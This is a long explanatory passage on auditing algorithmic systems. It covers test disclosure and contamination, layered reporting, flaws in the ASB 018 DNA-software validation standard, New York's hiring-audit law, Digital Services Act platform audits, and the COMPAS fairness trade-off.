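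Whether to publish test questions is harder to decide. If a developer trains a model on them, even by accident, the model's score no longer predicts how it will handle new ones. ISED says that evaluators would have to withhold a large share of a test to reduce this risk substantially, since developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training. How much to withhold is still under debate.

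Keeping a test secret makes it harder for outsiders to find its mistakes. The Princeton researchers discovered that a public customer-service test sometimes marked correct work as wrong. When they used a checked subset of its tasks, almost every agent was better at predicting its own success than it had seemed. If the tasks had been secret, the errors might have lasted for years. A sensible arrangement is to publish part of a test, keep the rest secret, and compare the scores. A model that gets 90% on the published questions and 70% on equally difficult hidden ones has probably seen the published ones before. Evaluators can also publish the hidden questions after their last use, as with secret test CVs, so that outsiders can check them then.

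Commercial secrecy is the weakest of the three reasons, and it doesn't appear in ISED's list of what to withhold. It protects the company being audited, which has the most to gain from hiding a bad result. The concern can be legitimate, since the vendor of the CV screener may have spent years working out how to score CVs, and a competitor could copy that work from a full description in a week. But checking a selection rate doesn't require the scoring formula, so the auditor can publish the criterion, the method, the ratios and the verdict, and show the formula only to a second auditor under a confidentiality agreement. If a vendor says the ratios themselves are a trade secret, readers should assume it has something to hide.

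### Showing different readers different amounts

ISED recommends "layered disclosure" for three groups of readers. The public gets enough information to understand the result without learning how to misuse the system. Trusted bodies, such as governments and independent overseers, can see more sensitive material under controls. Developers get detailed findings about weaknesses so they can fix them.

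For the CV screener, the public might get everything in the specific column of the table above, plus the verdict. A regulator or second auditor could also see the log, the test CVs and the application records with names removed. The vendor would learn which rule had rejected people with career breaks, but it shouldn't get the unused test CVs, since it could tune the model to pass them.

In the public version, the auditor should also state what was withheld, why, and who has seen it. Someone could investigate a claim such as "We kept back 300 of 400 test CVs so that vendors can't train on them, and the regulator has checked all 400." If the auditor leaves the material out without saying so, readers may not realise that it exists.

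Layered disclosure works only if the people trusted with the confidential logs read them. A regulator with two staff and 500 logs may never open most of them, and the public would have given up its own chance to check them for very little in return. It would help if the regulator published how many logs it checked and how many contained errors.

### Fixed or flexible templates

A report template could settle many of these questions in advance, but the network's members couldn't agree on how flexible it should be. UK AISI attributes the disagreement to the wide range of evaluations a template might have to cover.

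A fixed template lets readers compare reports line by line and notice missing items, so evaluators can't quietly drop an awkward one. However, the same template has to fit a multiple-choice exam, an attack on a model's safeguards and interviews with recruiters. ISED warns that overly rigid rules could encourage gaming or discourage new methods. An evaluator might fill every box with something technically true and have nowhere to report the most important problem.

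A flexible template avoids this but lets people skip whatever they would rather not discuss. Reuel and colleagues chose flexibility because evaluators have mostly not adopted forms they must complete by hand. Their system accepts partial entries and gives no grades, but it shows everyone the blanks. It is not yet clear whether embarrassment will be enough to make developers fill them in.

One solution is to make templates narrower. *STREAM* can offer a three-page form with worked examples because it began with only chemical and biological tests. A form for hiring tools could be just as specific, with a line for applicants whom the tool never scored. But someone has to write and maintain a separate form for each field. NIST is still working out how detailed to make its draft standard for documenting datasets and models. In its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets*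 (2025), NIST asked the public how to make its template "more specific or actionable".

The best compromise is probably a short compulsory core with optional sections for each kind of system. ISED's six items would make a good core, because they apply to almost any test and an honest evaluator already knows the answers. Every item should require an answer, but "we didn't measure this, because the employer had deleted the records" should be acceptable. Raji and colleagues advise against yes-or-no questions in checklists, which people can tick without thinking. An evaluator could easily answer yes to "Did you check for missing applicants?", whereas asking "How many applicants did the tool receive, how many did it score, and what happened to the others?" would have exposed the 240.

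## Audits that meet a standard but miss its purpose

A badly worded standard can cause failures across a whole profession, much as a badly worded question on a reporting form can let an auditor overlook 240 applicants. The most detailed evidence comes from forensic science, where American laboratories must test their DNA software before using it in criminal cases. Jin and colleagues compared a 2020 standard for these tests, ASB 018, with five audits that laboratories had published. All five audits could be read as compliant but fell short of the standard's own aims.

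### Software that weighs DNA evidence

A swab from a crime scene often picks up DNA from several people in unequal amounts. Probabilistic genotyping software estimates how well a particular person fits such a mixture, and reports the answer as a likelihood ratio (LR). For a mixture of three people, the ratio might be:

LR = P(DNA results, if the defendant and two unknown people contributed) / P(DNA results, if three unknown people contributed)

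A ratio of 10,000 means the results are 10,000 times more probable if the defendant contributed DNA to the mixture than if they didn't, not that the odds of guilt are 10,000 to 1. A ratio above 1 supports the claim that the person contributed, and is a false positive if their DNA isn't in the mixture. A ratio below 1 counts against that claim, and is a false negative if their DNA is in the mixture.

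An analyst has to tell the software how many people contributed DNA. In a real case nobody knows, so the analyst estimates the number from the DNA profile. Analysts often get it wrong, which can substantially change the ratio.

The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading products, said in March 2025 that 91 American laboratories were using it and that it had been used in more than 690,000 cases worldwide. Before using the software, each laboratory must run an "internal validation" that tests it on samples from known contributors. Jin and colleagues treat these studies as audits. They are mostly first-party audits, since the laboratory is checking a tool it wants to use.

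The main purpose of the audit is to find the range of samples on which the software is reliable, such as mixtures of up to four people with at least a certain amount of DNA. Federal judges relied on this range in *United States v. Ortiz* (2024) and *United States v. Johnston* (2025) when they excluded software results because the samples fell outside the limits established by the laboratory's testing. In *United States v. Anderson* (2023), the court found that the software complied with the relevant standards, including the board's, and counted this in favour of admitting the evidence, so a weak standard can affect what a jury hears.

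### The committee behind ASB 018

The American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS) set up its standards board in 2015, after a 2009 report by the National Academy of Sciences found serious shortcomings across forensic science. A subcommittee of OSAC, NIST's forensic standards organisation, wrote the first draft of ASB 018. The board's DNA committee revised it, and ANSI approved it in July 2020 under the consensus rules described earlier.

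The AAFS Standards Board's committees have 7 to 25 members drawn from six interest categories, according to its *ASB Newsletter* (2026). The process considers the views of forensic scientists, lawyers, academics and manufacturers, among others, according to Forensic Magazine's *AAFS Publishes New Probabilistic Genotyping Standard*. A lack of formal procedure therefore can't explain the standard's problems.

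The AAFS Standards Board's *Standard for Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (2020) uses "shall" for mandatory provisions that an assessor can check and "should" for good practice. This convention is sensible, but it indicates only whether a laboratory has to do something, and the rest of the sentence has to specify what.

### A deliberately lenient reading

Jin and colleagues took their reports from the only central public collection they knew of. The collection held five reports, totalling more than 280 pages, all about STRmix. Two came from New York City's medical examiner and one each from the Colorado Bureau of Investigation, the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office and the Maryland State Police.

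They then listed every "shall" that applied to a laboratory's own study, which gave 16 requirements. Where the wording was ambiguous, they chose the most permissive interpretation, because they wanted to know the least a laboratory could do and still comply.

| What the laboratory must do | What Jin and colleagues accepted |
|---|---|
| Perform "sufficient studies" to address variability | A test of at least two samples that captures one source of variability |
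| Evaluate the inputs that users change from run to run | Any experiment that changes an input |
| Evaluate whether it has the right types and numbers of samples for the intended use | Any claim in the report that the samples are appropriate |
| Document and keep its studies | The existence of the report |

On this reading, any audit would have met five of the 16 requirements. Three required only that a report exist, and two were met automatically because the standard defines the developer's own testing so broadly. All five audits also met the other 11.

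Jin and colleagues also worked out the standard's aims from its text and an accompanying factsheet, and compared those aims with what the laboratories did at five stages of the audit.

### What the audits missed

A likelihood ratio in a real case comes from the software and the analyst together, so an audit has to test both. The Palm Beach and Maryland laboratories gave the software the true number of contributors, which they knew because they had mixed the samples themselves. Their audits therefore couldn't detect errors that arise when an analyst misjudges that number. The 2021 New York audit used analysts' estimates. The analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person samples, and several false negatives occurred in samples where they had underestimated it.

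New York's report also claimed that a "trained analyst" would notice certain odd results and rerun the software correctly, but the laboratory never tested whether analysts do. Colorado's analysts may not have done the testing for their report. According to a memo at the front of the report, ESR, the organisation behind STRmix, supplied the summary and data files.

Relatives are another difficulty because they share more DNA than strangers do, which makes false positives more likely. Colorado and Maryland created mixtures of relatives' DNA to test this. The other three reports mention only mixtures with varying amounts of shared DNA, a description that fits almost any set of mixtures.

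At the next stage, the auditor should say what result would be good enough. None of the laboratories clearly did. They wrote that ratios for true contributors should be "high", or that repeated runs gave "close" values, without saying how high or how close. In Maryland's tests, false positives reached 1.3% and false negatives 16%, and the laboratory concluded that the software had performed as expected. A defence lawyer might consider 1.3% far too high, since at that rate 13 of every 1,000 people unconnected to a sample would get a ratio suggesting they had contributed to it. No report discussed what error rate the people relying on the evidence would accept.

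The measurements were often narrow. All five audits checked the software's accuracy only on DNA from one person, although the standard also lists simple two-person mixtures as suitable. To study degraded DNA, New York's earlier audit artificially degraded one sample from one person. It checked the ratio only for the true contributor, so it couldn't reveal a false positive.

The number of samples also varied widely, and no report explained why its number was enough. New York's 2021 audit tested 40 five-person mixtures for false positives and false negatives, while Maryland tested 17. To see why this matters, suppose a laboratory tests n mixtures and finds no errors. The highest error rate that would still give such a clean result at least 5% of the time is:

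1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is about 7% for 40 mixtures, about 16% for 17, and 78% for the two samples that satisfy the most lenient reading of "sufficient studies". The calculation is simplified, because a laboratory can compare each mixture with many people, but it shows that a clean result from a tiny test proves little.

When errors appeared, the laboratories were reluctant to call them failures. New York's earlier report described its false positives as "not a failure of STRmix", and its later one described some wrong answers as "non-intuitive". Many of these results may have occurred even though the software was working correctly, because two people can share so much DNA that the wrong one gets a high ratio. But a court still needs to know when this is likely to happen, whether or not the software is at fault.

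None of the five audits used the errors it found to set limits on the kinds of sample the laboratory would analyse, though Colorado's report advised analysts to "exhibit caution". Some laboratories decided to report any ratio between certain values, such as 0.001 and 1,000, as inconclusive. This removes weak false positives, but the laboratory would still report a ratio of 50,000 if the software gave one to the brother of a true contributor.

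Finally, outsiders would struggle to check the work. Most descriptions of the test samples were vague, and New York's earlier report plotted the ratios for people who weren't in the mixtures without listing the values. It described those ratios as very low or zero, but the plots showed several false positives.

### How the wording allowed it

Much of the problem comes from undefined terms. The standard defines validation as showing that a process meets its "predetermined specifications", but it doesn't require laboratories to write any down. It also repeatedly mentions the software's "limitations" without defining them. The factsheet says they mark the range of DNA profiles for which the software works, but assessors judge laboratories against the standard alone.

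The standard also defines the system as "software, or software and hardware", which leaves out the analyst. By this definition, a laboratory that tests only the software has tested the whole system.

Some requirements make sense only in combination, but the standard lists them separately. Studies must address accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision, and under a separate requirement they must evaluate user inputs. A laboratory can meet both requirements by measuring error rates with the true number of contributors, then changing that number in a different experiment and noting whether the ratio goes up or down. Neither experiment measures how often an analyst's mistake leads to a wrong answer.

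The requirements also use weak verbs. Laboratories must "address" precision, meaning how much the ratio changes when the software analyses the same data again. Palm Beach did so partly by citing its earlier study of an older version of the software. Laboratories must also "consider" the effect of overestimating or underestimating the number of contributors. A laboratory can consider this effect without measuring it, and it is hard to see how an assessor could prove that a laboratory had not considered it.

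The standard also has omissions. It requires test samples to represent the range that the laboratory intends to analyse, but it doesn't require the laboratory to state that range. None of the laboratories did, so Jin and colleagues couldn't check whether the samples represented it. The standard also often specifies what a study must include without specifying who must do the work, which allows the software's developer to do it.

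The standard's requirements do mention degraded DNA, so Jin and colleagues are slightly too harsh when they write that the requirements omit it. The list of characteristics that samples must represent covers only the number of contributors, their proportions and the total amount of DNA, but the next sentence of the same requirement requires studies to include compromised samples, with degraded DNA as an example. A laboratory could still choose one of the other examples, and it doesn't have to measure error rates on whichever it picks. The standard mentions shared DNA only in a definition.

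### How far the findings reach

Five reports are a small sample of the about 100 that Jin and colleagues estimate exist for STRmix in the United States, and laboratories that publish voluntarily may differ from those that don't. The five reports also resemble each other, probably because the laboratories used the developer's template and the same older guidelines. They provide no evidence about audits of other products.

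Three of the reports are older than the standard, and only Maryland's report includes a claim of compliance. Jin and colleagues suggest that the laboratories with older reports probably thought they already complied, since they uploaded no updates to the collection after 2020. This inference is weak because the standard only advises laboratories to review earlier work, and nobody has to upload anything. The older reports do show that a laboratory could meet a lenient reading of the requirements without changing its practices.

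The lenient reading is the most important limit. It shows what the standard permits, but a strict assessor might have failed some of the audits. The list of 16 requirements also omits some that apply to the laboratory more generally, such as the rule that a laboratory must derive its procedures for interpreting DNA from its validation studies. An assessor could argue that a procedure that ignores known errors breaks this rule.

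At least one laboratory seems to have read the standard more strictly than Jin and colleagues, who treated the main documentation requirement as met by any audit with a report. The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *OSAC Registry Standard Details* records that a state laboratory had only partly implemented ASB 018 from October 2023 until May 2025 because it hadn't yet met the documentation provisions.

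The standard's aims are also partly an interpretation. AAFS says in its *Factsheet for ANSI/ASB Standard 018* that such factsheets are not intended to interpret any part of a standard, so the board could reply that some of the "aims" were never its own. That defence would be awkward because it would leave the word "limitations" unexplained.

Two of the five researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases that involve this software, so they know unusually well how laboratories use it, but they may also have an interest in showing that the audits are weak. They disclose this work, and anyone can compare their quotations with the published reports. A single researcher made the initial judgements about compliance, but the standard was read so leniently that a second reviewer would be more likely to change a pass to a fail than a fail to a pass.

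### The case for flexible wording

The AAFS Standards Board's published replies to public comments help explain the standard's wording. One commenter warned that laboratories could run studies that met the standard but were "wholly inadequate". The board replied that it couldn't act on the comment because the commenter gave no specifics.

Several people also asked for a minimum number of samples, and the board explained that no single number would suit every laboratory. One laboratory might test a few four-person mixtures, find the results too unreliable, and refuse such samples in future. Another that plans to analyse them routinely needs a large set. The board is right, because a minimum of 50 would waste the first laboratory's time and might still be too few for the second.

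But the commenter had offered an alternative that would have allowed for both laboratories, which was to specify how a laboratory must decide whether it has enough samples. The board instead added a paragraph saying that laboratories must perform "sufficient studies" and that the board had set no minimum.

The board rejected a request for explicit tests on relatives because it thought more detail would be too prescriptive. In reply to a similar comment, it said a new section would cover relatedness, but the published section doesn't mention relatives. It also marked as accepted a proposal to require testing of the software by someone fully independent of the developer, but the published standard doesn't include that requirement. The board gave no reason for either difference in its replies.

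In a second round of comments, in November 2018, a commenter asked the AAFS Standards Board to say that laboratories "shall", rather than "should", consider the effect of a wrong number of contributors. The board agreed. The change made the duty mandatory, but laboratories still only have to "consider" the effect, so the requirement is almost impossible to violate. The board rejected proposals to apply the standard retroactively, require access to the source code, and make laboratories compare the software with rival programs. It said that internal validation does not require source code and that comparing methods is beyond the scope of any single validation.

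Flexible wording is useful in a field where equipment, caseloads and software differ. It also makes agreement easier, because a laboratory that tests 17 mixtures and one that tests 40 can both vote for "sufficient". Jin and colleagues accept that auditors need discretion, but argue that a standard can let each laboratory choose the value and still require it to set one, state it in advance and accept the consequences. The board's objection to a fixed number of samples doesn't apply to this proposal.

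A new edition may fix some of these problems. The AAFS Standards Board's *ASB Newsletter* (2025) announced in September 2025 that work on a revision had been approved. According to NIST's *OSAC Standards Bulletin* (2025), the revision will also cover how laboratories develop and verify their casework procedures, which is where limits on the use of the software belong. In November 2026, NIST's *open for comment at OSAC* listed no draft, and the AAFS Standards Board's *ANSI/ASB Standard 018* (2020) page still showed the first edition. SWGDAM, a separate group of DNA specialists, has drafted minimum requirements for the same kind of study in its *Internal Validation of Fully Continuous Probabilistic Genotyping Systems Module*, but the draft has no effective date yet.

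### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, by contrast, prescribes an exact calculation, but that calculation can miss what matters. As Gerchick and colleagues explain, if a tool selects applicants, the auditor calculates impact ratios from selection rates, as in the earlier examples. If the tool scores applicants, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample.

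Suppose the CV screener scores 100 men and 100 women, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. Recruiters read only the 20 highest-scoring CVs, 15 from men and five from women.

| Measure | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored above the median | 52% | 48% | 0.48/0.52 = 0.92 |
| Reached a recruiter | 15% | 5% | 0.05/0.15 = 0.33 |

An auditor who treats the screener as a scoring tool reports a ratio of 0.92, which is above four-fifths. The calculation is correct and the audit complies with the law, but women were a third as likely as men to have a person read their CV.

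Audits can also miss a gap when applicants don't state their sex or ethnicity. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women, so that the women's selection rate is 0.9 times the men's. It also selects 60 of 200 people whose sex is unknown. If those 200 were 100 men, 50 of whom were selected, and 100 women, 10 of whom were selected, the true ratio would be 0.38/0.5, or 0.76. Gerchick and colleagues found that many of the tools in published audits could break the four-fifths rule once they allowed for missing data. This doesn't show that the tools did break it, because the applicants with missing data might have fared equally well across groups.

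Employers also have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law covers their software. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening. Some of the rest may be breaking the law, and others may have legitimately concluded that it doesn't apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell which is true, a situation that Wright and colleagues called "null compliance" in a 2024 study summarised by Gerchick and colleagues.

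Wright and colleagues found 13 audit reports containing 386 impact ratios, 96% of which were above 0.8. The published audits may be the most flattering ones, because an employer with a poor result has good reason to decide that its tool falls outside the law. A fifth of the ratios had missing information, mainly for Indigenous groups.

In another study that Gerchick and colleagues describe, Groves and colleagues examined public comments on the law's rules and found that industry lobbying had influenced the definition of a covered tool. Lobbying had also helped limit the audits to race and sex, leaving out disability, pregnancy and age. Auditors told the researchers that they had difficulty getting the data they needed, and that the room for interpretation could help employers who wanted to cherry-pick.

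Even finding the audits was hard. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching company websites because they knew of no public city archive. Employers often overwrote an old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. One report disappeared before the team could verify its data.

The New York State Comptroller's December 2025 review, which DLA Piper described as critical of the city's enforcement, suggests that officials weren't catching these problems either. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found very little non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations in the same group, though nobody had ruled on them. The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

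### Audits of social media platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act gives auditors more freedom than either ASB 018 or the New York law. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which appeared in late 2024. It concentrates on the rules about recommender systems and about advertising that profiles children or uses sensitive personal data. Although the same law applied to every platform, the auditors differed considerably in their methods, technical depth and conclusions.

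Different conclusions may be justified, because one platform may obey a rule that another breaks. Two auditors would have to examine the same platform to show clearly that the verdict depended on the auditor. The differences in method are more worrying, because the platforms had identical legal duties.

The rules leave plenty of room for such differences. Evidence must be relevant, sufficient and reliable, but there is no threshold for how much is enough. Platforms must explain their recommender systems in "plain and intelligible language" and describe the "most significant" criteria behind their recommendations, but the rules define neither phrase. Two auditors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same explanation and both say they had followed the law. One might read the explanation, find it clear and pass the platform, while the other might ask 200 users what it means and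 fail the platform because 120 of them got it wrong.

The auditors followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than financial audits, though its methods come from financial auditing. An auditor inspects documents, watches staff carry out a procedure, asks questions, seeks confirmation from others, or repeats a procedure. These methods work well for checking that a company has a policy and that its staff follow it, but less well for a recommender system that responds differently to each user and may change the following week.

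They can also lead an auditor to rely on the platform's own account. Solarova and colleagues cite a study in which TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed to certain accounts by saying that the user had commented on similar videos, although those accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only whether TikTok provides explanations would not have discovered that these were false.

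Solarova and colleagues recommend adding tests with simulated users. To check the ban on profiling children for advertising, an auditor could create accounts for several fictitious 15-year-olds, have some watch football and others watch make-up videos, and compare the advertisements each group receives. If the advertisements kept matching the videos, the auditor would have reason to investigate. This would be a much more direct test than reading the platform's policy, but it would not be foolproof, since earlier TikTok audits suggest platforms may ignore some of what simulated users do.

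They also warn that overly standardised methods might not fit different platforms or keep up as those platforms change. As with the DNA software, this is a better argument against prescribing every step than against requiring auditors to explain what they counted as a pass.

### The faults that recur

The three sets of rules come from different fields, but they have several weaknesses in common.

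| Drafting fault | ASB 018 | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A key term is open to interpretation | "Limitations", "sufficient" | Which tools the law covers | "Plain and intelligible language" |
| No minimum result or evidence | No acceptable error rate, and no duty to set one | No minimum impact ratio | No threshold for sufficient evidence |
| The audit can miss how people really use the system | Analysts' estimates can stay out of the error rates | Median scores can stand in for the employer's cut-off | Checks on policies can stand in for tests of recommendations |
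| Outsiders can't easily check the result | Detailed reporting is not clearly mandatory | No central archive, and new audits replace old ones | Auditors vary in how openly they describe their samples |

Vague standards are only part of the reason audits miss their purpose. New York's rule on median scores is clear, and an auditor can follow it exactly while measuring the wrong thing. Making a standard more specific helps only if the people writing it have worked out what others need to learn from the audit. For this reason, the criterion audit described earlier includes questions about risk as well as a list of ratios.

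### Which remedies have evidence behind them

No trial has compared auditors using a loosely worded standard with auditors using a tighter one, so the evidence for each remedy is indirect. It is stronger for some remedies than for others.

The best-supported remedy is to make auditors state the limits of what they tested. In *Ortiz* and *Johnston*, laboratories had established such limits, and judges used them to exclude evidence. A stated limit can therefore have consequences that advice to "exhibit caution" probably wouldn't have.

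There is also reasonable evidence in favor of exact rules about calculation, which can expose mistakes even when they don't prevent them. New York's law specifies the comparison group, so Gerchick and colleagues could see that more than half of the audits contained a ratio that should have been impossible. By contrast, Jin and colleagues couldn't tell whether the test samples used under ASB 018 matched the laboratories' intended use.

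The Comptroller's review supports having someone independent recheck a sample of audits. It covered the same companies the city had reviewed, so a more thorough check probably accounts for much of the difference in findings. However, this is only one review, and some of the potential violations may turn out to be harmless.

The TikTok example supports testing what a system does as well as reading about it, because someone discovered the false explanations only by comparing them with what the accounts had done. The Texas laboratory offers weaker support for mandatory documentation. The laboratory took about 18 months to meet the provisions it had listed as outstanding, which suggests they required real work, but the public record doesn't show what changed or whether the audits improved.

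Several other proposals are plausible but untested. Jin and colleagues recommend involving people such as defence lawyers in drafting standards, which should name who is responsible for each task and spell out the necessary preliminary steps. Gerchick and colleagues want a central archive for audits. This would save researchers time, but it might also make employers more reluctant to admit that the law covers them.

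Drafting committees could try one of Jin and colleagues' suggestions immediately and at almost no cost. Before publishing a standard, they could ask someone to describe the laziest audit that would still comply. For ASB 018, that person might propose testing two samples, changing one input and declaring the results appropriate. The committee could then replace the duty to "consider" wrong estimates with something like this:

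"The laboratory shall have its own analysts estimate the number of contributors to each test mixture. It shall report the false positive and false negative rates using those estimates, state in advance the highest rates it will accept, and list the types of sample for which it will not use the software."

This wording sets no minimum number of samples and no maximum error rate, so it leaves laboratories the freedom that the board wanted to protect. A laboratory could still choose an error rate that is far too high, but it would have to put the rate in writing, where a defence lawyer could ask about it.

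## Why ethical best practice is hard to agree on

A standard can require a laboratory to write down the highest error rate it will accept, but someone still has to choose that rate. Testing can measure how often DNA software implicates the wrong person, but how often is too often depends on how bad it is to convict an innocent person compared with letting a guilty one go.

Auditors face two kinds of ethical question. One is which values an audit should test for, such as equal selection rates or equal accuracy. The other is how auditors should behave, for example when they collect personal data or take a company's money. An auditor who chooses a good test for discrimination could still run it on data that people never agreed to share.

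Researchers agree more about the problem than about how to address it. In 2025, more than 200 of them signed an open letter, according to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Defend the Scientific Consensus on Bias and Discrimination in AI*. The letter, *Affirming the Scientific Consensus on Bias and Discrimination in AI*, treats it as settled that AI can make discrimination worse, but describes the solutions as a matter of continuing research, innovation and policy.

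### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS scores estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Courts in Florida, Wisconsin and elsewhere have used them to help decide bail and sentences. For *Machine Bias* (2016), ProPublica's journalists obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
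|---|---|---|
| Share of non-reoffenders labelled higher risk | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Share of reoffenders labelled lower risk | 28.0% | 47.7% |

Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, rejected the conclusion that the score was biased. Its *Response to ProPublica* argues that COMPAS is equally accurate for Black and white defendants, and that the journalists' statistics ignored the two groups' different rates of reoffending. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a 2016 reply by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, also attributes the conclusion to faulty statistics.

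ProPublica stood by its findings, but agreed that about 60% of defendants labelled higher risk went on to reoffend, whichever group they belonged to. The two sides agreed on some of the most important numbers but disagreed about which ones measured fairness. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that the score might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's. A judge wants to know how likely someone with a high score is to reoffend, while a defendant who won't reoffend wants to know how likely they are to be labelled higher risk anyway.

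Northpointe also said that ProPublica had inflated the error rates by counting medium scores as "higher risk". ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* replies that counting only high scores made the disparity worse, since Black defendants who didn't reoffend were then three times as likely as white ones to be labelled higher risk.

### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that no choice of cut-off could have satisfied both sides. The argument uses four quantities, which an auditor calculates separately for each group:

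- **Base rate (p):** the share of the group who reoffend.
- **Positive predictive value (PPV):** the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- **False positive rate (FPR):** the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags.
- **False negative rate (FNR):** the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.

One equation always connects them:

FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR)

Here p/(1−p) is the number of reoffenders for each non-reoffender, (1−PPV)/PPV is the number of wrong flags for each correct one, and 1−FNR is the share of reoffenders the tool correctly flags. If the two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ.

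Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 people in each of two groups. Its PPV is 0.8 and its FNR is 0.2 in both, but the base rate is 50% in group A and 20% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Share of flags that are correct (PPV) | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
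| Share of non-reoffenders flagged (FPR) | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But people in group A who won't reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged as people in group B who won't.

The tool's owner could try to equalise the false positive rates, but then one of the other measures has to give way:

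| Equal in both groups | Unequal | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV 80%, FNR 20% | FPR | 20% | 5% |
| FPR 10%, FNR 20% | PPV | 89% | 67% |
| PPV 80%, FPR 5% | FNR | 80% | 20% |

If the FPR and FNR were equal across the groups, a third of the flags in group B would be wrong, so a judge who treated every flag alike would be too harsh on the people flagged in that group. If the PPV and FPR were equal instead, the tool would miss 400 of the 500 reoffenders in group A, which would be bad for their victims.

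There are two exceptions. If the base rates are equal, all the measures can be equal too. If the tool predicts perfectly, there are no errors to share out. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that these are the only exceptions to a closely related conflict. They asked for scores that mean the same thing in each group, and for the average score to be equal across groups both among people who reoffend and among people who don't. The proof applies however the scores are produced, so replacing the software with a panel of judges who estimate risk wouldn't remove the conflict. (A tool that only says yes or no has slightly more room. If it never flags anyone wrongly, its FPR is zero in both groups even if it misses some reoffenders, but COMPAS was nowhere near that.)

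In the Broward County data, the base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If PPV and FNR had been equal across the two groups, the equation implies that the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. In ProPublica's figures it was 1.9 times. The base rates therefore made some imbalance unavoidable, but not this exact one, because COMPAS also missed a much larger share of white reoffenders.

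### What more evidence can't settle

More data would make these figures more precise, and better auditors would make fewer mistakes in calculating them, but auditors would still have to decide which measure to compromise on. Even if they agreed on every number in the table of options, they could disagree about which row was fairest.

Evidence can show how each choice would affect people. Chouldechova considers a simple sentencing rule under which a high-risk label brings the maximum penalty and a low-risk label the minimum. If the two penalties differed by ten months, then at the error rates ProPublica reported, defendants who wouldn't have reoffended would serve an average of about 4.5 extra months if they were Black and 2.4 if they were white. If a high score led to a place on a treatment programme instead, wrongly flagging someone might do no harm, and the greater injustice might be failing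 to flag someone who would reoffend.

Someone also has to decide how much each kind of error matters. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. Suppose a lower cut-off would catch ten more reoffenders and wrongly flag 50 more people. At a ratio of 2.6, catching the ten justifies only 26 wrong flags, so the change does more harm than good. At a ratio of 15, it justifies 150, so the change seems well worth making. A statistician can do this calculation, but the ratio includes a judgement about liberty and safety.

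The base rates are also open to dispute. ProPublica counted someone as reoffending if they faced new charges, since nobody can count undetected crimes. If police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, part of the gap in base rates comes from policing. Collecting more of the same data would only measure that distorted gap more precisely.

The most serious challenge to the impossibility result is that few people need exact equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) looked for selections of people that nearly equalised FPR, FNR and PPV between groups. Allowing a difference of five percentage points, they often found such selections when base rates differed by up to ten points, and occasionally when they differed by up to 20. They tested 32 combinations of an outcome and a characteristic such as sex or race, drawn from five real datasets, and only three had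 no solution. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), which argues for keeping conflicting measures side by side, cites another study, of 18 datasets, that also found the theory often overstates the conflict in practice.

A vendor shouldn't be able to cite a theorem and stop looking for a fairer model, and auditors should ask what the vendor tried. But Bell and colleagues searched data in which the outcomes were already known, so they showed only that a nearly fair selection existed. They leave open the problem of how a model could find one in advance. In one diabetes dataset, such selections existed only when the tool chose between 5% and 10% of people. The 30-point gap in the worked example is also well outside the range they describe.

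Even when a solution exists, someone has to choose the margin. With a margin of five points, false positive rates of 5% and 10% count as equal, although one group is wrongly flagged at twice the rate of the other. Bell and colleagues sensibly recommend setting the margin in advance and consulting the people involved, but choosing it still requires a value judgement.

Hiring adds another measure, equal selection rates, which Chouldechova thinks can suit employment but are hard to justify for predicting crime. Suppose 50% of the men and 39% of the women who apply for a job meet its requirements, and the CV screener forwards exactly those people. It has made no errors, but the women's selection rate is 0.78 times the men's, so it fails the four-fifths rule. Two auditors who agree on every number in the audit might still disagree about whether the employer should rethink its requirements or the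 tool worked correctly.

### Collecting data about people

The second kind of ethical question is about the auditor's own conduct, often in handling data. To find out whether a product works worse for a small group, an auditor usually needs more data about that group, which intrudes more on its members' privacy.

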